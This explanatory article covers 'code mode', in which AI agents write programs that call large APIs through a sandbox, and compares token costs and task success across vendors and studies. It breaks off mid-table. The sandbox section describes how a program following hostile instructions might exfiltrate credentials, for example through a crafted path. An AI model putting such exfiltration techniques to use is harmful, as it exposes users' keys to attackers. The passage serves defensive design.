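# Code mode: giving AI agents whole APIs through generated code, and the risks of broad access

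## What problem does code mode solve?

Code mode is a way for an AI agent to operate other software. The agent writes a short program that makes the calls needed for a task, a restricted environment runs the program, and only the program's output returns to the language model behind the agent. Cloudflare, an American company whose network delivers and protects websites, introduced the name in September 2025; Anthropic and OpenAI offer much the same method as "programmatic tool calling". The usual alternative is to give the model a description of every available operation and have it request operations one by one. This works well for a handful of operations but gets expensive with hundreds, and full descriptions of the thousands of operations in a large service are too long for most models to process at once.

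### How an agent calls a service

An agent is a language model running in a loop. The model generates a request for an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to select its next step. Suppose a company has switched off an old server and asks its agent to delete every DNS record that still points there. (DNS, the domain name system, translates names such as shop.example.com into the numerical addresses of servers, and each record is one entry in it.) The company manages its records through Cloudflare's API, the interface that other programs use to operate the service. Each operation in an API is an endpoint, so one endpoint lists DNS records and another deletes a record. According to its current documentation, Cloudflare has over 2,500 endpoints across all its products.

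The model reads and writes text in units called tokens, each of which may be a word, a syllable or a punctuation mark. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. A tool is an operation that the model may request, and its definition consists of a name, a prose description and a schema of the parameters the tool accepts. For example, the parameters for deleting a DNS record would include the record's identifier. Tool definitions must share the context window with the user's request, the conversation so far and any data the agent has fetched.

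In direct tool calling, the usual method, the model has learned to output a special marker that doesn't correspond to any ordinary text, followed by a message in JSON, a standard notation for structured data. The message names a tool and supplies its arguments. Varda and Pai explain in *Code Mode* that the surrounding software then pauses the model, makes the call, and feeds the result back as further input. The agent with the DNS task would request the list of records, read the whole list, pick out the entries with the old address, and request the deletions.

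The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic launched in November 2024, gives agents a uniform way to discover and call tools on outside servers. An agent can use an MCP server even if their developers have never heard of each other. This made it easy to add tools, and by late 2025 Anthropic was describing agents with hundreds or thousands of tools across dozens of servers. As the number of tools grows, their definitions and the results of calls to them take up more of the agent's context window.

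### What the definitions cost

Most MCP clients, the agent's side of the connection, load every tool definition at the start. An agent that has to delete some DNS records therefore also loads the definitions for video streaming and load balancing.

Glama's *Cloudflare MCP Server*, a directory site's copy of Cloudflare's project description, reproduces the company's token counts for its own API. With full schemas, 2,594 tools would take up 1,170,523 tokens, or about 451 each. Keeping only the required parameters would reduce the total to 244,047, or about 94 each, but would hide what the optional parameters let the model do. Pasting in the API's machine-readable specification unchanged would take about 2 million tokens.

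| What the model receives | Tokens | Share of a 200,000-token window | Share of a 1-million-token window | Share of a 2-million-token window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,594 tools, full schemas | 1,170,523 | 585% | 117% | 59% |
| 2,594 tools, required parameters only | 244,047 | 122% | 24% | 12% |
| Code mode | about 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.05% |

According to *Code Mode*, Carey's post announcing Cloudflare's server for its whole API, the company counted the tokens with tiktoken, a library that splits text the way OpenAI's models do. Other companies' models split text differently, so their totals would differ somewhat.

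A window of 200,000 tokens is too small for either version, but many models now have larger ones. *Large Context Window AI Models*, a page on the listing site LM Market Cap, lists 196 models with windows of a million tokens or more. The largest window listed is 2 million tokens, for xAI's Grok 4.20, and OpenAI's GPT Astra has 1.1 million. Cloudflare's full definitions would overflow Astra's window and take up well over half of Grok's. Meta claims ten million for Llama 4 Scout, but LM Market Cap lists the window that providers offer as 1.3 million, and AI Central's *The million token models* reports independent tests in which the model's recall degraded beyond one million.

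A few models can now hold the full definitions of Cloudflare's API as tools, and many can hold the reduced ones. The remaining problems are mostly money and attention. At the $1.25 per million input tokens that LM Market Cap lists for Grok 4.20, reading the full definitions once costs about $1.46, and the model goes through its context again at each step of the loop. Providers reduce this cost by caching the unchanging beginning of a prompt, but adding or removing a definition mid-conversation invalidates the cache, according to the Model Context Protocol project's documentation. Some providers also charge more for long prompts. When Willison (2026) compared prices in March 2026, in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, the higher rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro began at 200,000 tokens, and Cloudflare's reduced definitions alone exceed that.

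Few agents need as many as Cloudflare's 2,594 tools, but the definitions for smaller collections also use many tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) describes five common servers (GitHub, Slack, Sentry, Grafana and Splunk) whose 58 tools take about 55,000 tokens. That is roughly 950 tokens per tool, twice Cloudflare's average. Slack's eleven tools account for 21,000 of them. Inside Anthropic, tool definitions had reached 134,000 tokens before anyone trimmed them.

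A crowded context also leads models to make more mistakes with tools. Anthropic says the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and using the wrong parameters, especially when tools have similar names. In its internal tests with large tool libraries, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose from 49% to 74% when it searched for tool definitions instead of loading them all, and the later Opus 4.5's rose from 79.5% to 88.1%. The stronger model gained less, so a crowded context may do less harm to the newer models that have since replaced both, but two internal results aren't enough to establish that.

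Before code mode, designers of MCP servers simplified their APIs and offered agents less. Cloudflare ran a separate server for each product, each with a fixed set of tools, but Carey recounts that hand-maintained servers could not keep pace with 2,500 endpoints. The context space that tool definitions took up therefore also limited how much of a service an agent could reach, although nobody had intended it to.

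### What the results cost

The other expense arises once the agent starts working. In Anthropic's example, a user asks an agent to download a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attach it to a customer's entry in Salesforce, a sales database. The model requests the document, and the whole transcript enters its context. To attach it, the model must make a second call that includes the full text, so it writes the transcript out again, token by token. For a two-hour meeting, reading and rewriting the transcript could add 50,000 tokens. Writing it also costs more than reading it, because providers charge more for output tokens than for input tokens. For GPT Astra, output costs five times as much, at the prices on LM Market Cap. A model may also make mistakes when it copies a long text, and the task fails if the document is larger than the context window.

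None of this work requires a language model, because a program can store the transcript in a variable and pass it on unchanged. *Code execution with MCP* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the program that Anthropic proposed instead. The first statement fetches the document and stores its text in a variable, and the second passes that variable to Salesforce. The model writes a few dozen words of code and never reads the transcript.

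The DNS task shows the same thing with many small results in place of a large one. If the domain has 400 records and 30 of them point to the old server, direct calling brings all 400 into the context, and an agent that deletes records one at a time then needs 30 further turns of the loop. Under code mode the model could write this, with invented names for the functions:

```
const records = await listRecords({ domain: "example.com" });
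const stale = records.filter(r => r.address === "192.0.2.10");
for (const r of stale) await deleteRecord({ id: r.id });
return stale.length + " records deleted";
```

The program returns one line to the model, so the model does not receive a list of the records the program deleted unless the program includes it.

Code helps here because the rule for choosing records is simple enough to state in advance. If the company had asked its agent to delete the records that "look abandoned", the model would have to read and judge them itself, even if it used a program. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, the current documentation for its version of code mode, rates the method a weak fit for work in which each call depends on the model's reasoning about the previous result. Docker's *Code Mode* similarly says that for agents that mostly make one or two independent calls per turn, writing a script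 adds effort and brings no real benefit.

### Where the method came from

Researchers had tried code in place of structured calls before MCP existed. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed CodeAct, a framework in which an agent writes every action in Python and reads the output or error message before acting again. The paper compared code with JSON and plain-text actions on 17 models, using 82 tasks that typically required several calls to several tools, with at most ten turns per task. Code gave the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models. The best performer, a November 2023 version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON, and needed about two fewer turns on average with code than with either alternative.

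Those results are now dated, and they were uneven even at the time. Most of the open models solved fewer than one task in twenty in any format, which leaves little to compare, and one commercial model, Claude Instant, did clearly better with JSON. Wang and colleagues designed the framework to let agents use loops, conditions and existing software packages. They do not list using fewer tokens for tool definitions among its advantages.

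Cloudflare's *Code Mode* brought the idea to MCP on 26 September 2025. Varda and Pai converted an MCP server's tools into functions in TypeScript, a typed form of JavaScript, and gave the model a single tool that runs code. They reported that agents could handle more tools, and more complex ones, in this form. They suggested that this was perhaps because models have seen code from millions of real projects but only contrived examples of tool calls. The CodeAct experiments partly support this explanation. On tasks with just one call, where loops and variables bring no advantage, most models did as well or better with code, but the gains were smaller for commercial models, whose makers had probably trained them on JSON calls. Developers can therefore remove the advantage of familiarity by training models on tool calls, but the saving on copied results does not depend on familiarity.

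This first version still loaded the entire typed interface into the context, so it reduced the space taken up by results but left most of the space taken up by definitions. Anthropic's post of 4 November 2025 addressed both. It suggested storing each tool as a file that the agent opens only when it needs that tool, although Willison pointed out that the company released no code. On 24 November, Anthropic launched programmatic tool calling in beta, along with a separate search function for tools. Cloudflare announced the server for its whole API on 20 February 2026, according to mcp.directory's *MCP context bloat*. The model receives two functions, one to search the API's specification and one to execute calls, and their definitions take up about 1,000 tokens however many endpoints there are.

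### Who offers it now

Cloudflare has since extended the method beyond its own API. Its MCP server portals, which put several servers behind one address, can replace all of those servers' tools with a single code tool. Cloudflare's *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026) states that this is the default on every portal.

In Anthropic's version, Claude writes Python that runs in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code can reach. Developers mark which tools the code may call. Tools that come through Anthropic's MCP connector are not eligible, which is odd because the method started with MCP. OpenAI's models write JavaScript, which can call MCP tools, according to OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*. Vaughan's *Programmatic Tool Calling* (2026) dates the feature to the general release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026.

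Docker, the software container company, has a code mode in its agent product, and so does the agent software OpenClaw. OpenClaw's *Code Mode* says its feature is separate from the one of the same name in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Docker's and OpenClaw's versions differ in how much context they use, which affects cost. Docker puts the typed declarations of all the wrapped tools in the description of a single tool, so a long list of tools still takes up a lot of context. OpenClaw hides the catalogue from the model and has the model's program search it, much as Cloudflare does with its API.

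## How does an agent reach thousands of endpoints through two functions?

Cloudflare's server for its whole API gives the model two functions, search() and execute(), each of which takes the text of a JavaScript program as its only parameter. The definitions that Carey prints don't refer to any product or endpoint, so the model looks up what it needs to know about DNS records or firewalls while it works. It does this by writing programs that read the API's description and return the relevant part.

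### Search first, then execute

The description is an OpenAPI document, written in a standard format that companies use to describe their APIs to other software. It lists every path in the API, such as the path for a domain's DNS records, and the methods a program may use on each one. GET reads data, POST creates something, PUT replaces it, PATCH changes part of it and DELETE removes it. A path and a method make up an endpoint. For each endpoint, the document gives a short summary, the parameters and the structure of the response.

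When the model calls search(), the server starts a sandbox in which the whole document is available as a variable, and runs the model's program there. The document is too long for most context windows, but a program can easily loop over every endpoint, keep the ones whose path, product or tag matches a condition, and return a list. The model receives only that list. The program has no function for calling the API, so a search can't change anything.

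OpenAPI documents usually define a shared structure once and refer to it wherever it is needed. Cloudflare replaces these references with the full definitions in advance, so a program can find everything about an endpoint in one place. The model can then write a narrower search that opens a single endpoint's schema, for example to list the values one field can take.

Once the model has found the endpoints it needs, it writes a program for execute(). This program has a function that sends requests to the API, so it can make several calls in a row, check each response, fetch long lists page by page and use the result of one call in the next. Again, only the value the program returns enters the context.

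Cloudflare also offers this design as a toolkit for companies with large APIs. According to Cloudflare's *Build a Code Mode MCP server*, programs in the toolkit's execute() can also read the OpenAPI document, so a model can look up a detail and use it in the same program.

### Protecting a website in four calls

In Carey's example, a user asks an agent to "protect my origin from DDoS attacks". In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines flood a website with traffic until it can no longer serve visitors. The origin is the server that holds the website, and Cloudflare's network filters the traffic between it and the public. The agent first reads Cloudflare's documentation and learns that the origin needs DDoS protection rules and a web application firewall (WAF), which blocks malicious requests.

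It then searches for the endpoints that control these rules. In simplified form, the program could look like this:

```
async () => {
  const wanted = ["firewall/waf", "rulesets"];
  return Object.keys(spec.paths).filter(p =>
    p.includes("/zones/") && wanted.some(w => p.includes(w)));
}
```

A zone is Cloudflare's term for a domain and its settings, and a ruleset is a group of rules for handling traffic. Each ruleset belongs to a phase, which is a stage in the processing of a request. Carey's own program also returns each endpoint's method and summary. The whole example takes four calls:

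| Call | What the program does | What reaches the model | What stays outside its context |
|---|---|---|---|
| search() | Finds endpoints for a zone's firewall and rulesets | Ten endpoints, each with its method, path and summary | All other endpoints, and the parameters and schemas of these ten |
| search() | Opens the schema of the endpoint that lists rulesets, and extracts the possible phases | The names of ten phases, including one for DDoS protection and one for managed firewall rules | The rest of the schema |
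| execute() | Requests the zone's rulesets and keeps three fields of each | The name, phase and kind of three rulesets | The other fields in the API's response, and the credential |
| execute() | Requests the current DDoS rules and managed firewall rules | Nothing, in the program as printed | Both sets of rules, and the credential |

The agent learns from the list of three rulesets that the zone already has managed DDoS and firewall rules, so it only has to inspect and adjust them.

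The documentation matters more here than the four calls suggest. Cloudflare handles DDoS protection as one phase among many in its general ruleset system, so none of the ten endpoints has "DDoS" in its path or summary, and an agent that filtered for that word would have missed them all. The model can search well only if it already knows the provider's vocabulary, from its training or from something it has just read.

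A real run would probably also take more than four calls. The program that extracts the phases goes straight to a position more than ten levels deep in the schema, but nothing the model has received so far shows how the schema is nested. A model would have to guess or return part of the schema first. The programs in execute() use the zone's identifier without showing where the agent got it. The last program has no return statement, so the rules it fetches never reach the model. Carey writes that the agent can now update the sensitivity levels, but this program only reads. Changing the protection would need at least one write request.

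Extra calls use few tokens, so none of this undermines the design. The four programs and their results come to roughly a thousand tokens, on top of the thousand for the function definitions. An agent could make many more searches before using as many tokens as the full tool definitions would.

### What Cloudflare has changed since

The server now has more than two functions. Cloudflare's documentation, updated in October 2026, lists a third, docs(), which searches its developer documentation. In the example, the agent could use docs() for the reading before the four calls, instead of a separate server or a web search. Glama's copy of the project description also lists whoami, which returns the connection's user or account so a client with several accounts can tell them apart. That copy puts the total at about 1,100 tokens.

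The server also cuts off results at about 6,000 tokens, because a carelessly written program could return megabytes of data. It keeps the first items of a long list whole, shortens long strings, and adds a marker to show the model where something is missing. An agent that saves a result directly to a file can turn the limit off for that call.

The limit shortens what the model receives, but Cloudflare's toolkit guide warns that truncation does not reduce the work the API has already done. If a program deletes 400 DNS records and its descriptions of them exceed the limit, the model gets a shortened list even though the program deleted all 400.

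### The sandbox and the credential

Because the model writes a new program for each task, nobody has tested the program before it runs. Cloudflare runs it in an isolate, a separate instance of V8, the engine that also runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Browsers run code from websites that their users have no reason to trust, so V8's developers already had to keep such programs apart. According to Cloudflare's *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, the company's whole platform for customers' programs has run on isolates since it launched.

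Containers, the more common alternative, package a program with its own copy of an operating system's files. Varda and Pai prefer isolates because they start in a few milliseconds and need only a few megabytes of memory. Cloudflare can therefore create a new isolate for every program and delete it afterwards. This is good for security because a program can't leave anything behind for the next one. However, the agent must fetch data again for a later call unless the earlier program returned them.

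The isolate has no file system, so the program can't read or change files on the server. It also has no environment variables, the named settings where server software often stores credentials. The ordinary JavaScript functions for contacting other machines fail by default. A program that followed hostile instructions therefore couldn't read a credential from the server's settings and send it to an attacker's website.

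But the program still has to reach the API, and the API accepts only requests that carry a credential. The host, the trusted software that starts the sandbox and runs outside it, solves this by giving the program a request function. In the toolkit's sample code, the MCP client sends the credential to the server along with its own request, and the host reads it before it sets up the sandbox. The rest happens as follows:

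1. The program calls the request function with a method, a path and any data it wants to send.
2. The call leaves the sandbox and reaches the host, which checks that the path begins with a slash.
3. The host joins the path to the API's fixed address, adds the credential and sends the request.
4. The host passes the API's response back to the program, without the credential.

Checking that the path starts with a slash protects the credential. Suppose the API's address is api.example.com and a program supplies ".attacker.example/" as the path. Without the check, the host would join the two into api.example.com.attacker.example and send the credential to that different site. For this reason, the guide tells developers to validate paths and not to accept arbitrary destinations.

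If the API rejects a request, the sample host code raises an error that contains only the numeric status. The program can catch the error and try something else, but the reason for the rejection doesn't reach the program or the model unless the developer also passes on the API's explanation.

The host can also let the program make ordinary network requests and intercept each one. According to Cloudflare's *Egress control*, it can then block or log the request, add a credential, or allow only certain destinations. Varda and Pai argue against relying on such filters for code mode. It may be hard for the developer to identify exactly which traffic an API needs, and for the model to predict which requests the filter will block. A function with defined parameters avoids both problems.

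Varda and Pai conclude that a model cannot possibly write code that leaks a key, which is true of the key the host holds if the host code is correct. But a program can read whatever the API returns. If a response contains a password or another credential, the program can return it to the model or pass it to a different endpoint. Cloudflare's guide tells developers to keep secrets out of responses and the OpenAPI document. The credential's scope, not the sandbox, limits what a program can do through the API.

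### What the design compresses

The thousand tokens that the model reads in advance are too few to describe more than 2,500 endpoints, at less than half a token each. The full description is as long as before, but it stays on the server, and the model reads only the parts it looks up. The agent can still call just as many endpoints.

A client that adds "codemode=false" to the address of Cloudflare's server gets a separate tool for each endpoint instead of the two functions. Cloudflare intends this setting for clients that run code mode themselves. It changes how the model learns about the endpoints and calls them, but not what the credential permits.

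When Cloudflare adds a product, someone only has to update the OpenAPI document. According to Glama's copy of the project description, the server uses a fixed release of the document, so a new endpoint becomes searchable once the server's developers replace that release through a reviewed code change.

An agent may still be able to call an endpoint that is missing from the OpenAPI document. The toolkit's sample host code checks that a path begins with a slash, but not that it appears in the document. On a server built this way, a model that knows a path from its training or a web page could call it without finding it in a search, whereas under direct tool calling a model can't call a tool it hasn't been given. Deleting an operation's description from the document only makes the operation harder to find, so a developer who wants to withhold it must block it in the host code or leave it out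 of the credential's scope.

### Other ways to offer many tools

Several other designs keep long lists of tools out of the model's context. They differ in where any generated code runs, how much the model reads before and after each call, and what developers have to maintain.

| Design | Where generated code runs | Tool descriptions in the context | Results in the context | What developers maintain |
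|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and execute | On the API provider's server | A few general functions, then whatever the model looks up | What the program returns | The OpenAPI document, the sandbox and the host code |
| Code mode on the client | In a sandbox supplied with the agent | Typed stubs for every tool, in the original version | What the program prints | A secure sandbox for every agent |
| File tree of stubs | In a sandbox with a file system | Folder and file names, then the files the model opens | What the program prints or returns | The sandbox and an up-to-date set of files |
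| OpenAI's programmatic tool calling | On OpenAI's servers | Definitions of the tools in use | What the program outputs | The tools, with a description of what each returns |
| Tool search | Nowhere | Short descriptions, then the definitions the model loads | Every result in full | Clear groups and descriptions, and sometimes the search function |
| Router with direct calls | Nowhere | Definitions of the tools the router selects | Every result in full | The router and a fallback for its mistakes |
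| Command-line programs | In a shell, on a computer or in a container | Brief instructions, plus any help text | Whatever the commands print | The programs, and an environment with a shell |

Cloudflare's first version of code mode ran on the client, so whoever built an agent had to supply a secure sandbox with it. Cloudflare then moved the sandbox to the server, and any MCP client can now use code mode by calling two ordinary tools. This means the provider has to run programs written by other people's models. Cloudflare was unusually well prepared to do this because it already sold isolates as a product.

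When the code runs on the provider's server, the sandbox can reach only that provider's API. If Google and Salesforce each ran their own search-and-execute server, a program on Google's server could fetch the meeting transcript from Google Drive but couldn't send it to Salesforce, so the text would have to pass through the model's context. A sandbox on the client can call both services from one program.

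Carey acknowledges that code mode on the server solves the problem for only one API, and that agents rarely work with just one. Cloudflare addresses this with its MCP server portals. The program runs in an isolate at the portal and can call each tool on the connected servers as a typed function, so data can move between services without entering the context. A portal can also offer search and execute instead of a single code tool if the client adds a setting to the address Cloudflare provides.

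#### What the stubs leave out

A program that passes data from one call to the next has to match the format of what each call returns. In Varda and Pai's example, the TypeScript stubs specify the inputs but allow any output. The model then has to guess the field names, or run the tool once and look at the result.

Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, added short handwritten descriptions of each tool's return value to the stubs, which considerably raised the success of two weaker models. OpenAI asks developers to declare the structure of a tool's output, and advises them to have the model call the tool directly when they don't know that structure in advance. OpenAPI documents usually describe responses as well as parameters, so search() can supply this information. In the DDoS example, the list of phases came from a response description.

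#### Finding tools through files

Anthropic proposed storing each tool as a file, relying on models' skill at navigating folders. Each MCP server has its own folder, with a name such as "google-drive" or "salesforce", so the agent can list the folders and open files only in the relevant ones. As an alternative, Anthropic suggested a search function that would let the model request only tool names, names and descriptions, or full definitions.

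An agent can also use the file system to save intermediate results and continue later, or to keep a program that worked and reuse it. Cloudflare's disposable isolates allow neither. But someone has to run a sandbox with storage, limit its resources and monitor it, and Anthropic lists this work among the overhead that direct tool calling avoids.

#### Programs that pause

In OpenAI's programmatic tool calling, the generated JavaScript runs on OpenAI's servers, while the developer's functions run in the developer's application. Each run of the JavaScript gets a new V8 environment without network access, a general file system or the ability to install packages. When the program calls one of the developer's functions, it pauses until the application sends back the result, and it may pause several times before it finishes. OpenAI's servers therefore never need the credentials that those functions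 use.

With this method, results take up less of the context, but the model still needs the definitions of the tools its program will call. OpenAI handles those separately, through tool search. The two features combine less smoothly than Cloudflare's pair of functions because a running program can't search for tools, so the model has to load every definition it needs before the program starts.

#### Loading definitions on demand

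With tool search, the developer marks some tools for deferred loading, and the model receives their full definitions only after searching for them. OpenAI's *Tool search* recommends putting deferred functions into named groups. The model then starts with only each group's name and description. If a deferred function isn't in a group, the model still starts with the function's name and description, so deferring it leaves out little more than the parameter schema.

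OpenAI can run the search itself, or leave it to the developer's application when the available tools depend on the project or customer. Either way, it adds the loaded tool definitions at the end of the context so that they don't invalidate the cache.

For a very large API, even the group descriptions take many tokens. OpenAI advises fewer than ten functions per group, so Cloudflare's 2,594 tools would need almost 290 groups. If each name and description took 20 tokens, the model would start with about 5,800 tokens, several times as many as with Cloudflare's two functions. That is manageable, but the number grows with the API. More importantly, the model still calls the tools one at a time and reads every result in full, unless the developer adds programmatic tool calling.

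Two functions can also replace a long list of tools without any generated code. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (Malik, Talasu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway by Solo.io that stands in front of ordinary MCP servers. It gives the model two general functions, which the model uses to look up the tool it wants and call it. Their definitions take about 170 tokens, compared with roughly 55,000 for GitHub's 80 tools. The description stays small and fixed because the model looks tools up on demand, which it can do with or without code. Code also lets the model combine calls and filter their results before reading them.

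Cloudflare has added a simpler kind of search to its software for building agents. According to *Agents SDK reduces MCP schema conversion, adds exposure controls for MCP* (2026), a developer's software can now search with a phrase such as "create issue", request the documentation for one of the matches and then run a program. The search results also show which operations need a person's approval.

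#### Choosing tools before the agent starts

A router chooses tools for the agent. In Rai's version, a search by meaning first narrows the catalogue to 30 candidates for the task, and a small fine-tuned model then picks the few that the agent will see. The agent can call these tools directly or through stubs in a program.

Choosing the tools took about a second and a half in Rai's tests, and the router can leave out a tool that the task needs, so Rai added a fallback. If the selected tools aren't enough, the agent tries again in code mode with a search over the full catalogue. If that fails too, it goes back to direct calls and may request more tools up to twice. Developers who use a router therefore have to maintain a second model and a fallback for when it chooses badly.

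#### Using the command line

An agent with access to a shell, a text interface for operating a computer with typed commands, can use the programs that companies already provide for human developers. The model saw millions of shell commands in training, and most command-line programs can print their own help text. Malik and colleagues at Microsoft count almost no tokens for tool definitions in this design, but they estimate that agents still need 200 to 600 tokens of instructions.

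Commands return text laid out for human readers, and the layout can change. Malik and colleagues cite a Docker command whose output changed between versions 23 and 24, which could break a program that expected the old columns. Credentials are also more exposed than in Cloudflare's design. According to Anthropic's *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP* (2026), a command-line program usually keeps its credential in a file on disk, where other commands in the same shell may be able to read it.

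Malik and colleagues judge the command line much less secure than MCP, but their comparison assumes an unrestricted shell on the user's machine and a properly configured MCP server. A shell in a locked-down container would be more secure than they suggest. Carey's narrower objection, which doesn't depend on that assumption, is that many environments have no shell, and that where one exists, it gives an attacker more to exploit than an isolate does.

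#### Google's tools

Google does not appear to offer a direct equivalent of code mode. Its Gemini API documentation lists code execution, web search and a guide to combining built-in tools with a developer's own functions, but not programmatic tool calling or tool search. *Gemini API tooling updates* (Cocirio and Schmid, 2026) presents the combination feature, which dates from March 2026, as a way to use both kinds of tools in one request and carry context from one call to the next. Code mode has nearly the opposite purpose, since it keeps intermediate results out of the context. Developers can still use code mode with Google's models by supplying their own sandbox, as Rai did with Google's open model Gemma.

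#### When an API is large enough

Most services don't need search and execute. Anthropic advises developers to build a small number of tools around what users want to do, rather than one for every endpoint. For example, a single tool that creates an issue from a discussion thread works better than four tools for fetching the thread, reading its messages, creating the issue and attaching a link. But a small set of tools is unlikely to cover a service with hundreds of distinct operations, such as Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud or Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines. For these services, Anthropic recommends a server that accepts code, with Cloudflare's as the example to follow.

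Cloudflare makes a similar distinction within code mode. Its guide recommends a single code tool, with all the stubs in its description, if the stubs fit comfortably in the context. It recommends search and execute for APIs whose complete schema should stay out of the context.

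## How much does it save, and does the agent still do the job?

Cloudflare's two functions take up 99.9% fewer tokens than its full tool definitions would. That figure covers only what the model reads before it starts work. To delete old DNS records, for example, the agent also has to search for the right endpoints, write a program and read its output. When researchers measured complete tasks, code mode used up to 90% fewer tokens than direct calling in some tests and more in others. The agents usually succeeded about as often as they did with direct calling, though some did much better and a few models did much worse.

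### What the headline figures count

Dunkel (2026), in *DADL*, reports a similar reduction. DADL is a format for describing web APIs to agents, and its public library held 1,833 tools for 20 services in April 2026. Giving the model every definition would take about 142,000 tokens, while giving it two functions for searching and executing takes about 1,000, a 142-fold reduction. Dunkel notes that this counts only the tokens needed to tell the model which tools exist, and that every search and program uses more.

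The reduction depends on how many tools there are and how long their definitions are. Cloudflare's full definitions average 451 tokens and DADL's 77, so Cloudflare gets a 1,170-fold reduction from a catalogue only 1.4 times as large as DADL's. Compared with Cloudflare's shorter definitions, which leave out the optional parameters, the reduction is 244-fold. For the median service in Dunkel's library, which has about 92 tools, code mode reduces the definitions only 5.9-fold. It can save more on a single service if the definitions are as long as those of GitHub's server.

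Anthropic's figure of 150,000 tokens reduced to 2,000 is an illustration, based on its example of copying a meeting transcript into Salesforce. Anthropic describes no experiment behind it and doesn't break down either total. It also calls the reduction "a time and cost saving of 98.7%", which doesn't follow from a token count, because the model has to write a program and output tokens cost more than input tokens.

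### Counting a whole task

A simple formula gives the number of tokens the model processes during a task:

```
tokens per task = definitions × turns + results + calls or code
```

A turn is one pass of the model through its context. The model reads the definitions on every turn, so the formula multiplies them by the number of turns. It also rereads earlier results and the calls or programs it has written, so each of these counts once for every turn it is in the context. The formula leaves out the user's request and the general instructions, which are often similar under both methods.

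In the DNS task, 30 of a domain's 400 records point to the old server. Suppose the agent has ten DNS tools with definitions of Cloudflare's average length, each record takes 50 tokens, each call or program takes 100, and each of two searches returns 1,000. Apart from the definition length, these sizes are invented. The table omits the short confirmations after each deletion.

| Method | Turns | Definitions | Results | Calls or code | Total tokens |
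|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct calling, one deletion per turn | 32 | 144,000 | 620,000 | 53,000 | 817,000 |
| Direct calling, all deletions in one turn | 3 | 14,000 | 40,000 | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| Code mode | 4 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Code mode uses about an eightieth of the tokens used by an agent that deletes one record per turn, but a sixth of those used by an agent that requests all 30 deletions together, as many models can. A reported saving therefore means little unless we know how the agent in the comparison worked. Most of the saving in this example comes from keeping the list of records out of the context, not from the shorter definitions.

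Prompt caching discounts the unchanging beginning of a prompt, which lowers the price of these tokens but not their number. If a cached token cost a tenth of the normal price, 32 readings of the definitions would cost about as much as four at full price. Caching helps direct calling more than code mode, because direct calling makes the model reread more. But cached text takes up just as much of the context window, and caching doesn't make the first reading or the model's own writing cheaper.

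### Savings on complete tasks

Rai tested agents on complete tasks in a simulated company with 12 servers and 42 tools for work such as billing, customer records, logs and deployments. Some tasks required a chain of lookups, and others changed data on several servers. A program inspected the simulated data to check each outcome, so an agent couldn't pass by claiming success. Rai fixed the hypotheses and the analysis in advance and kept 119 tasks sealed until the final runs.

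Three fairly small open-weight models did the tasks. In code mode, they had a search function and could run up to three programs per task.

| Model | Tokens per task, direct calling | Tokens per task, code mode | Reduction | Median time, direct calling | Median time, code mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26,602 | 4,362 | 84% | 4.9 s | 3.6 s |
| Gemma-4-26B | 16,779 | 5,112 | 70% | 5.7 s | 6.4 s |
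| Nemotron-3-Nano | 74,608 | 7,553 | 90% | 6.2 s | 4.6 s |

These are large savings for a catalogue of only 42 tools. The gain in speed was smaller. Qwen and Nemotron typically finished about a quarter sooner, but Gemma took longer with code mode, and one of its runs lasted 890 seconds. Rai's simulated tools answered instantly, so programs that make many calls in a row might save more time on real servers, where each call has a delay. Rai also counted cached and uncached tokens alike, so the bill would probably fall by less than 70% to 90% with a provider that discounts cached tokens.

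In *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) found that code mode used fewer tokens, less time and fewer turns than direct calling on ten real MCP servers. They used 34 tasks from MCP-Bench, a collection of tests for agents that use tools, and the savings held for all three models tested, which newer OpenAI models have since replaced: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Direct calling often took dozens of turns, while code mode usually needed one or two program runs. Code mode saved more tokens when a task involved two or three servers, as the formula predicts, because direct calling would have passed more definitions and results through the context. However, unusually slow runs were more common with code mode, mainly because the agent sometimes spent a long time searching for tools.

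#### When code costs more

On short tasks, code mode can use more tokens than direct calling. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks that required many independent calls, such as looking up the population of every country on a list. Code used more tokens until a task needed about 26 calls, because its prompt contained longer instructions. With 30 calls, direct calling used 3,559 tokens and code used 3,380. With 48 calls, the totals were 5,097 and 3,535. Each extra call added about 85 tokens to direct calling but only about 9 to code, since a program can apply the same function to a whole list.

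This test left out most of code mode's usual savings. The model wrote one program and the run ended, so it never had to reread the definitions or carry a long result from one turn to the next. On another set of tasks, where each call depended on an earlier one, code used 1.5 times as many input tokens. A developer whose agent makes a few short calls per request may well see the same increase.

#### What happens to the bill

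*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) calculated costs in money and took caching into account. The study covered two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5. In the code-only condition, a single tool that runs Python and shell scripts replaced the agents' usual separate tools for working with files and running shell commands. The agents did 93 computation tasks and 100 tasks from SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair real software projects, with three runs of each task.

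The table compares the code-only agent with the cheaper of two alternatives, the agent's normal tools or a shell without the special editing tools.

| Agent | Task | Difference in cost | Difference in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Computation | −24.6% | 0.0 points |
| Codex | Computation | −6.7%, not significant | +2.5 points |
| Claude Code | Repairing software | +14.4%, not significant | −1.7 points |
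| Codex | Repairing software | −19.9% | +0.3 points |

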